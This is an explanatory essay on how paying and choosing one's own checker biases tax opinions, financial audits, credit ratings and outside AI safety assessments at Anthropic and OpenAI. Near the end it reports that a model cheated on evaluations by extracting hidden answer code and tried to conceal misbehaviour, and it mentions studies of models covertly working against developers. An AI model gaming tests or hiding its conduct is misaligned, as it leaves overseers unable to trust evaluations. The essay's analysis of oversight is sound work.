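One American reform required taxpayers to tell the IRS about "reportable transactions", which are deals with features that suggest a tax shelter. The most serious are "listed transactions", which the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance. Disclosure makes an audit more likely, which makes a shelter less attractive.

The fines for staying silent are modest for a large company. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Final Regulations Implementing 2010 Changes in Reportable Transaction Disclosure Rules Issued* gives the maximum for each year:

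| Type of transaction | Individual | Company or other entity |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Other reportable | $10,000 | $50,000 |

A company hoping to save $10 million might accept a $50,000 fine as a cost of the deal. It would worry more about losing its protection from a $2 million penalty. The Treasury had already proposed that taxpayers who failed to disclose a reportable transaction could not use professional advice as a defence against penalties (Federal Register 2003). Three commenters objected that this could deny the defence to taxpayers who had behaved properly. In 2004, Congress nevertheless made disclosure a condition of the defence for these transactions.

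Promoters also had to register shelters and keep lists of investors for the IRS. The IRS (2007) cited breaches of these rules among its grounds for penalizing Jenkens & Gilchrist. With an investor list, the IRS can turn one investigation into hundreds of audits, so buyers who know it can get the list can't count on going unnoticed.

Congress also raised the penalty on promoters who make false statements about a shelter's tax benefits to half of their gross income from the activity. A promoter who pays only that penalty keeps the other half, so a seller of template letters, who has low costs, can still profit. The penalty hurts promoters who have high costs or also face refund claims and prosecution.

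### Opinions that no longer protect the buyer

The 2004 law also stopped taxpayers from using certain opinions to show that they reasonably believed their tax treatment of a reportable transaction was correct. Tax Notes' *Sec. 6664 Definitions and special rules* sets out the first exclusion, which covers opinions from a "material advisor" (broadly, a well-paid adviser on the deal) who helps organise, manage, promote or sell the transaction, or who is related to someone who does.

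The Internal Revenue Code also excludes advisers paid by a material advisor for work on the deal and advisers whose fees depend on the tax benefits being upheld. The Treasury can add other financial interests to the list. Even an independent adviser's opinion doesn't count if it rests on unreasonable assumptions or relies unreasonably on what the taxpayer or anyone else has said. These provisions were still in force in November 2025.

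This rule targets the main features of the shelter trade. If it had existed in 1997, Akin Gump's Steele opinion might not have protected its buyer, because the firm had earlier worked for Bankers Trust. The older test of reasonable reliance already let a court reject a bad opinion, but only after a dispute about everything the taxpayer had known. A buyer can often apply the newer rule before paying, by asking who designed the deal and who is paying the lawyer.

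The rule also has gaps. The ban on contingent fees does not clearly cover a fee set at a percentage of the expected tax saving but payable whether or not the saving is upheld, though the Treasury could extend the ban to such fees by regulation. The rule also does not address the simplest kind of opinion shopping. CCBJ lists eight conditions for escaping the penalty, and none concerns how many lawyers refused before one agreed. A taxpayer could consult several independent lawyers, pay them all by the hour and use only the favourable letter. A court might see this as bad faith, but only if it learned about the refusals.

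Congress later went further in *Section 6664*, which rules out the reasonable-cause defence for reportable transactions that fail because they lack economic substance. Roughly, a deal lacks economic substance if it changes little for the taxpayer except the tax bill. No opinion can protect the buyer of such a deal from the penalty, however independent the adviser. This removes the incentive to shop for protection, but it also penalises someone who took careful advice on a borderline deal and turned out to be wrong.

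If a certificate brings legal protection, as an AI safety certificate would if it shielded a developer in court, some buyers will want it without caring whether the examination was any good, and sellers will compete to supply it cheaply. Legislators who grant the protection therefore need to specify which certificates do not count. The tax rules suggest excluding certificates based on facts that a buyer can check in advance, such as who pays the examiner, as well as on the quality of the work.

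Changing the penalty rules reduces demand for opinions only from people who want protection from penalties. Enron also used its opinions to support its reported income, and an accountant might still have accepted a letter that no longer persuaded the IRS.

### Regulating what the letter contains

The Treasury also tried to improve the opinions themselves through Circular 230, its rules for professionals who practise before the IRS. Special standards for "covered opinions" took effect in 2005. According to FindKnowDo's *IRS Issues Final Circular 230 Regulations Eliminating Special Rules for Covered Opinions*, advisers on certain issues had to describe all the relevant facts, apply the law to them and analyse every potential tax issue, or else include specified disclosures.

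Many advisers preferred to add a disclaimer. Reinhart's *IRS Issues Much Anticipated Final Regulations on Circular 230* describes practitioners trying to opt out of the rules by putting one at the bottom of most e-mails. A typical disclaimer warned readers that they could not use the advice to avoid penalties. According to the official explanation in Tax Notes, commenters agreed that the rules had encouraged misleading disclaimers, even on messages that contained no tax advice.

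The Treasury removed the covered-opinion rules in June 2014 and put all written tax advice under a single standard, section 10.37. The IRS's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014) records that the "overwhelming majority" of comments supported the change. Advisers must still use reasonable assumptions and may not rely on facts that would be unreasonable to believe. But as Schreiber explains, compliance now depends on all the facts and circumstances, not on whether the letter addresses each requirement.

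The complaints are good evidence that the old rules were a nuisance, but weaker evidence that they did nothing about shelters. Commenters said the rules gave taxpayers little benefit, but the rules were part of a campaign to protect public revenue from some of those taxpayers. The disclaimers may even have helped, because a shelter buyer had little use for a letter that disclaimed penalty protection. Clients with everyday questions could ignore the warning, but the rules still burdened a great deal of honest advice to reach a small amount of abusive advice.

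### Which measure ended the boom?

The order of events makes it hard to credit any one reform. Rankin, in *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny*, reported that three of the Big Four accounting firms told a Senate hearing they had stopped marketing the disputed shelters. Ernst & Young said it had already disbanded the group responsible. Congress had not yet passed the 2004 law, so the disqualified-opinion rule cannot explain why those firms withdrew. They had an obvious reason to present themselves as reformed, but firms facing audits and possible charges would also have had good reason to withdraw.

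The later measures overlapped. The disqualified-opinion rule came in 2004, the covered-opinion standards and the KPMG settlement in 2005, and the end of Jenkens & Gilchrist in 2007. During those years advisers faced new rules and could also see a large accounting firm under criminal supervision, a law firm closing and former colleagues under indictment. Any of these could explain a fall in shelter sales. The remaining sales are also hard to count, because sellers who break disclosure rules are the least likely to appear in the figures.

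The prosecutions probably had a large effect, since they threatened individuals with prison and firms with closure, while most of the civil penalties cost only money. But the prosecutions came years after the sales and needed evidence of fraud, which an aggressive opinion on an unsettled question may not provide. The disqualified-opinion rule can take away a letter's value without proof that anyone lied. The historical record doesn't show how well either approach would have worked alone.

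The government had already broken up much of the earlier trade before the 2014 repeal of the covered-opinion standards, so a quiet period afterwards would not prove that the standards had been useless. Otherwise, the repeal might have tested their effect, because the other rules remained. A commentary in Tax Notes welcomed the repeal's practical benefits but asked what would prevent the "inevitable next round of aggressive tax planning".

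## Why does choosing and paying the checker bias the result, and by how much?

A company that chooses and pays its own checker can get an overly favourable report in three ways. It can ask several honest checkers and publish only the most favourable answer (selection). It can make future work depend on the result, so that a checker writes a more favourable report than they believe is justified (pressure). Or the checker can sincerely adopt the client's view without noticing (unconscious bias). These need different remedies. For example, a heavy penalty for dishonest reports doesn't prevent selection, because the checkers' reports are all honest.

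### How honest assessors can produce a misleading pass

Suppose an honest but imperfect assessor passes an unsafe AI model 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. A developer with an unsafe model goes to five such assessors and publishes only a pass. If the assessors judge independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer has a pass to publish about 67% of the time.

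Suppose a reader starts from even odds that the model is safe, then sees a published report that it passed. The report looks the same whether the developer asked one assessor or five. If the developer asked one, safe models produce 90 passes for every 20 from unsafe models, so the chance that this model is safe is 90/110, or 82%. If the developer asked five, a safe model almost always gets at least one pass and an unsafe one does 67% of the time, so the chance falls to 100/167, or 60%.

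| Assessors asked | Unsafe model gets a pass | Safe model gets a pass | Chance that a model with a pass is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 53% |

The hidden refusals matter far more than the pass. A reader who knew that one assessor had passed the model and four had refused would estimate about a 0.1% chance that it is safe.

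These figures depend on the assessors' errors being independent, meaning that one assessor's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to make it. Real assessors may use the same public tests and read the same documents from the developer. If their errors were identical, asking five assessors would be no better for the developer than asking one. Suppose instead that the five give identical verdicts half the time and judge independently the other half. An unsafe model then gets a pass 44% of the time, and a model that gets a pass has a 69% chance of being safe.

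Shared errors therefore make shopping less rewarding, but they also make an honest second opinion less useful, since the second assessor misses the same problems. Assessments can also be linked in a way that helps the developer, which can learn from each refusal what the assessor tested and prepare better for the next assessor. That would push the 67% higher.

A large developer can easily afford this kind of shopping. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so five would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. A developer could also sound out assessors informally before hiring any, or ask one assessor to consider five different scopes.

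Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built an economic model of the same process in credit ratings. Each rating agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, and the issuer sees several and discloses the best. The issuer gains little from shopping when assets are simple, because the agencies roughly agree, but estimates of complex assets spread out, and the best one is well above the asset's true quality.

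If assessors' scores scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of two scores is too high by about 5.6 points on average, and the highest of five by about 11.6. Doubling the scatter doubles both errors. AI safety testing has few common standards, which is a reason to expect a wide scatter.

### When does a checker give in?

Pressure acts on a checker who has already seen the problem. Coffee's argument that gatekeepers fail when they gain more than they lose from a bad approval can be turned into a simple condition. A checker who cares only about money will yield if

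D × F > q × (L + R)

Here D is how much refusing to sign off lowers the checker's chance of being retained, and F is the future fees at stake. In the opposing terms, q is the chance of being found out, L is the resulting liability, and R is the value of the lost reputation.

If a client is certain to drop a checker who refuses (D = 1), future fees are $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the checker gains $10 million by yielding and loses 5% of L + R on average. L + R must therefore exceed $200 million to deter the checker from yielding. That threshold would fall to $50 million if the chance of discovery were 20%. It would fall to $40 million if the chance of discovery stayed at 5% but the client had only a one-in-five chance of leaving after a refusal (D = 0.2).

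| Rule | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the client appoints the checker, or the client can't dismiss it | Lowers D |
| Rotation after a fixed term | Lowers F, because the work would end anyway; may raise q, because a successor sees the old work |
| Ban on selling the client other services | Lowers F |
| Back-checks, inspections and disclosure | Raise q |
| Liability to relying parties | Raises L |
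| Safe harbour for the checker | Lowers L |
| Public record of how each checker's past reports turned out | Raises R |

The condition leaves out honesty, which for many professionals is the main reason to refuse. It also assumes that the checker could always pay L. An assessor whose business is worth $20 million can lose at most that amount, so at a 5% chance of discovery its expected loss is at most $1 million, even if a court would award $200 million.

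The people who decide whether to yield may also not be the ones who bear most of the loss. Arthur Andersen earned about $55 million from Enron in its last year as auditor. With D at 1 and q at 5%, one year's fees alone would justify yielding unless L + R exceeded $1.1 billion. Andersen had several billion dollars of annual revenue, so it had more than that to lose. Either its people thought discovery was much less likely than 5%, or the partners who depended on Enron expected to bear only a small share of the firm's loss. The second explanation also fits the tax lawyers at Jenkens & Gilchrist.

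A checker can be under pressure without being explicitly threatened. In *Commentary on Legal and Managerial “Cultures” in Corporate Representation*, Arbogast (2009) recounts how Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, asked who had invested in Chewco, a partnership Enron was using to keep debt off its books. Michael Kopper, the Enron employee running it, refused to answer, saying the deal was "behind a black curtain". According to Arbogast, the lawyers knew that nobody senior would risk delaying the deal over what they would call a legal technicality. The lawyers stopped asking, and the deal closed on December 30, 1997.

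### When the checker believes the favourable answer

People who have a reason to prefer one conclusion read ambiguous evidence in its favour without realising it. The psychologists Max Bazerman and Don Moore, with several colleagues, argued that most biased audits arise this way, without opinion shopping or a corrupt bargain.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test of this. It gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the others imagined that they worked for a different company doing business with it. Those who imagined the company as their client were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though the client was fictional and paid them nothing.

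*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants valued a fictional company while acting for either the buyer or the seller. Everyone read the same information, but those acting for the seller gave higher values. The gap remained when the researchers asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, which suggests that the participants at least partly believed their valuations.

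Real audits differ from these experiments in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. Auditors may have worked with the same managers for years and depend on them for their careers. But they also have colleagues who review their work, and they can be sued. The 30% is a relative figure, so if it applied to the 20% pass rate for unsafe models in the earlier example, that rate would rise to 26%. A model whose developer picked a pass from five assessors would then have a 56% chance of being safe, instead of 60%.

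This kind of bias is a problem for the yielding condition, because a checker who sincerely believes the report is right doesn't expect anyone to find a fault in it. Raising q or L may make such a checker more careful, but the reason to favour the client remains. Changing who appoints and pays the checker might remove it, and researchers tested that directly with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

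### Do companies get better audit opinions by switching?

Financial audits are a good place to look for opinion shopping because listed companies publish an auditor's opinion every year. Managers most want to avoid a going-concern warning, in which the auditor expresses doubt that the company will survive the coming year.

Early American studies compared the outgoing auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one. The new opinions weren't generally more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping didn't work. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used a different comparison and found that British companies did shop successfully.

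The older method compared audit opinions before and after companies switched auditors, which can be misleading. In an invented example, 100 companies get clean opinions, their business deteriorates, and they all switch auditors. The next year 40 of them get warnings, but 60 would have if they had all kept their auditors. The comparison shows warnings rising from zero to 40, so switching looks harmful even though it prevented 20 warnings.

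Lennox therefore used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it changed. Companies tended to choose the option with the lower predicted chance. This effect disappeared when he left out the companies that had kept their auditors.

In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals, even though American rules required companies to promptly report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements. Dismissals that looked like shopping also came later in the reporting period, perhaps because companies waited to see what their auditor would conclude or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

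The audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees auditors, was more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. But independent members were then more likely to leave the committee. Lennox couldn't tell whether managers had removed them or they had resigned in protest.

The 17% is an estimate from a statistical model, since no company reports that it is shopping for an opinion. It is a share of auditor dismissals, so it excludes companies that keep their auditor. Most companies do in a given year, and some of them may be keeping a lenient one.

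Later studies using Lennox's method differ on whether companies can shop successfully within an audit firm. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that companies in China got better opinions by changing the partner in charge within an audit firm. They succeeded more often when they were economically important to the audit firm, and less often when it was a partnership rather than a corporation. Both results fit the yielding condition, since an important client raises F and partners in a partnership tend to have more of their own money at risk. But *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully only by changing audit firms.

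Some companies that switch are avoiding a mistaken warning. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) covers American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. Companies did avoid going-concern warnings by switching, but those that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy. They tended to choose offices that gave few mistaken warnings, and their later accounts were of higher quality than those of companies whose attempts failed. Similarly, a safe model in the five-assessor example fails 10% of the time, so its developer has a fair reason to seek another assessment.

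Looking at what a company does after it switches auditors helps separate these cases. In *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) studied changes in accounting estimates. For example, a company that decides a machine will last ten years instead of five spreads its cost over more years and reports a higher profit now. They compared the three years before with the three years after each of 1,809 auditor switches at 1,528 American companies between 2004 and 2015.

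Managers made a discretionary change that raised profit in 2% of company-years before a switch and in about 4.5% afterwards. Changes that managers did not choose, such as those following a lawsuit or a tax audit, did not become more common. Companies that made the profit-raising changes after switching were also more likely to have to correct their accounts downwards later.

The rate more than doubled, but in over 95% of company-years after a switch, no such change occurred. DeFond and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the new auditors knew what was going on or were fooled, because a new auditor knows less about the client than the old one did. A later version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report*, which *Management Science* accepted, again found successful shopping, though it was harder where the new auditor was high-quality or the company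 had strong governance.

The same pattern appears in advice on executive pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* covers large British companies from 2002 to 2008. Executives got bigger pay rises in the year their company switched its main pay consultant. Companies that only added consultants showed no such effect, which is evidence against the simplest selection explanation, in which more opinions always help the buyer.

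### Did rating agencies bend, or did issuers pick?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds sliced into layers. Losses fall on the bottom layer first, so the top layer can earn AAA, the highest credit rating. The issuer paid the agencies that rated these layers. If it disliked a preliminary rating, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating hidden.

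Ratings could become inflated in two ways. In pure shopping, every agency sticks to its standards and the issuer hides the bad ratings. In "catering", the agency itself relaxes its standards to keep the business. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) modelled agencies that weigh the fee for a generous rating against the damage to their reputation. In their model, ratings are more inflated when many investors trust them and when the economy is booming, because the agency is less likely to be caught. Competition can also increase the inflation, since an issuer who gets a harsh rating can try another agency.

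*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested the two explanations on 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. If issuers were only shopping, a CDO with AAA ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) should have been safer than one with a single rating, since two agencies had honestly judged it to be AAA. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, because they accepted a slightly lower return on CDOs with both ratings. The difference was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, or three times the price of a rating.

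They were wrong. CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies were less likely to suffer an "event of default", a contractual trigger such as a missed interest payment. Their odds were about 0.28 times those of CDOs with both ratings, or 0.37 times after adjusting for how risky investors had thought each deal was.

To see how this happened, Griffin and colleagues examined the agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57%. Differences like these would normally change how much of the pool deserved AAA. But in the larger sample, among layers that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by dollar value.

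The agencies closed the gap by adjusting their results. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically added 7% beyond what its own model supported. In a similar comparison based on differences in the agencies' assumptions about the underlying loans, Moody's added 3.5%. CDOs with larger adjustments tended to have larger downgrades later, which suggests that the adjustments didn't reflect real information the models had missed.

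Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that as a manager he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. He said the banker took it to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

This is good evidence of catering, but only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and those deals may have differed from the rest in ways that the data don't show. The poor results of CDOs with two ratings come mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. CDOs with two ratings from earlier years did about as well as the others or slightly better. Issuers may also have sought two ratings for their weakest deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated investors.

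In an earlier study, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz instead found that layers with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as the shopping theory predicts. But they looked at the securities inside CDOs, not the CDOs themselves, and their data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. They also noted that more than 80% of the layers had two or three ratings, so shopping for a single good rating could not explain most of the collapse.

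Competition between rating agencies may do harm even outside a crisis. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings of ordinary corporate bonds went up and became worse at predicting default. Something similar may happen with audits of companies' internal controls, where *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports more shopping in highly competitive markets. Encouraging many AI assessors to compete could therefore backfire if developers choose their assessors.

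### What changed after the crisis?

Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeated the CDO tests with post-crisis data. This time, CDOs with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one. But more CDOs had only one rating, and the agencies disagreed less often than before. Owlett took this as a sign that issuers were now shopping through informal conversations, which don't produce a rating that they would have to hide.

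A larger re-examination covers Europe, where since 2013 issuers have had to get at least two ratings for securities of this type. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 12,469 securities to compare those issued from 1998 to 2007 with those issued from 2014 to 2018. It examines the extra return that investors demanded, on the theory that suspicious investors demand more.

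Over the whole period, the extra return investors demanded was about 14% lower for securities with more than one rating. They demanded more when the agencies agreed, apparently because they suspected the agencies of catering to issuers. After the reforms, agreement no longer raised borrowing costs, and the agencies agreed on about 75% of securities, down from 85%. Signs of shopping remained because issuers could still get three ratings and hide the worst.

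Karimov and colleagues acknowledge that the crisis itself may have caused the change. Judging by prices is also a problem, because in the American data the adjustments that predicted later downgrades had no visible effect on the return investors demanded when they bought. If investors missed catering before 2008, their lack of concern after 2013 is weak evidence that it had stopped.

### Can reputation keep checkers honest?

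If the gatekeeper idea is right and checkers guard their reputations, the market should solve much of this problem. Even a large client would then pose no special risk, because its failure would also damage the checker's reputation the most.

Francis (2000) made this kind of argument in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He had studied offices of the five biggest audit firms and found that auditors were tougher on their larger clients, allowing them less freedom in their accounts and giving them more going-concern warnings. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, but the finding still deserves weight. F alone doesn't predict who will yield, because a big client may also raise L and R.

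Reputation seems to work worst when a market is booming. *Lawyers in the Perfect Storm* (Sargent, 2003) quotes Coffee's observation that gatekeepers are "largely a nuisance to management" when share prices keep rising. Eager investors don't ask for a trusted name, so it loses much of its value just when clients are most tempted to cut corners.

A checker's incentive to be honest also depends on where its income comes from. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) showed in a model that concern for reputation isn't always enough to make a rating agency tell the truth. As agencies came to earn more of their income from complex products, they had less reason to protect their reputation in other business. An assessor that also does other work, such as ordinary security testing for many customers, would have more to lose from a bad AI report than one that only does AI assessments.

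A checker also has a reputation among its clients, who may prefer it to be lenient. Arbogast, who spent 32 years in finance at Exxon and ExxonMobil, argued that big companies can choose among many law firms of similar quality, so the firms compete by being accommodating. He based this judgement on case histories and did not measure the effect. Frenkel (2015) concluded that credit rating agencies had less reason to guard their public reputation in markets like CDOs, where a small number of issuers returned repeatedly, than in corporate bonds. Assessors of frontier AI are in a similar position because they have only a handful of possible clients, each of which releases new models often and will remember which assessors were difficult.

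## Who chooses, pays and edits AI safety assessors today?

In September 2026 two of those few clients, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. They announced the first arrangements that autumn. Each company chose its own assessors and kept the right to have confidential material removed from their reports. Some of the assessors take no money for the work, so they avoid the pressure that fees put on auditors and rating agencies. But they still depend on the developer for access.

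### Anthropic's assessors

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other assessors, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

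Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's access better than its authority, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

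Anthropic gave up the veto a month after that essay appeared, which addresses part of the complaint. But a company without a veto can still decline to commission a report the following year. After the October announcement, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) still questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

METR said it took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment there that ran from August to late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied only free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use, and that METR mostly used them to analyse data.

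Accenture's engagement is closer to an ordinary audit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the firm, although Anthropic said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such assessors should see or how they should report.

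Anthropic also says that assessors should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass that test more easily than a small specialist would, since it has many other clients. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. As with Arthur Andersen and Enron, the assessment fee alone doesn't show how much the relationship is worth to the assessor.

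### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors have described their own terms, notably in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of these statements, with criticism, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

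| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward); probably a test of its monitoring later | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access |
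| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on extra access; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; publishes findings as the work progresses |

Transluce's terms show that a developer can influence an assessment at almost every stage without changing its conclusions. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It decides whether they get more access than first agreed, reads the report before release, and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

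Transluce won some protection in return. It keeps editorial control, and it will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report and so can see what the public can't. But the committee's members may not be secure in their positions if Lennox's findings about independent members of American audit committees also apply here.

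The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is important because OpenAI will give Transluce at least one such model. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the committee will learn of it, but the public will read only about the released models. The contract would then produce what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error".

Unlike the others, Goodfire has OpenAI's researchers as its main readers. They will use its findings to improve their models, which to Mowshowitz looked "a lot like" contract work. He also relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a firm that might one day be bought by the company it examines has far more at stake than any assessment fee. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's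 models safer, but outsiders would do better to treat it as technical help than as an attestation.

Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

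OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. One of its managers said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since Apollo Research and Transluce will see material that outside testers have rarely seen, but only the part OpenAI has agreed to show them.

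### A blind test with a private result

A developer that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them, and an assessor that holds a copy of the model could leak it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose four-level scale Brundage and colleagues set out, worked with Google on these risks. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which neither side had to trust the other with its secrets.

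The encrypted questions and the model went into a sealed computing environment at Google. Special hardware let both parties confirm that only code they had approved would run there. Google never saw the questions, AVERI never saw the model's parameters, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This prevents a developer from training its model for the test or substituting a better-behaved one after the parties have agreed on what to test.

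AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. That may be reasonable for a trial of a new method, since a small test could produce a misleading score. But the technique protects only the steps between choosing the model and grading it. A developer could still commission five equally secure tests and publish only one of the reports.

### Who can change a report?

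Before the embedded programmes, assessors had fewer written protections. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

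METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The evaluation did little to test the informal understanding, because METR's overall judgement was mild. METR noted cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, but concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models and did not reach the most serious threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. An informal understanding would face a harder test if the assessor concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

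The same evaluation shows how much can depend on one choice of method. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
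|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A developer that wanted to reassure a regulator would prefer 11 hours, and one that wanted to impress customers might prefer 270. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. If a client could choose which figure appeared, its assessor could satisfy either wish without writing anything false.

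In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reported that negotiations over the restrictions continued into that month. According to its summary of the companies' replies, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would be free from a veto, though the parties had presumably been working on those terms for some time.

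Developers have a real interest in secrecy because a detailed account of how they train their models could help competitors. They would also show assessors much less if assessors could publish everything they saw. Lawyers who give opinion letters must also keep their clients' confidences. But the developer usually decides what counts as confidential, and the evidence behind an embarrassing conclusion will often include confidential information.

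### What Anthropic cut from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can change a finished report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models build better models might advance faster than anyone could check. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

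METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny recounts that METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

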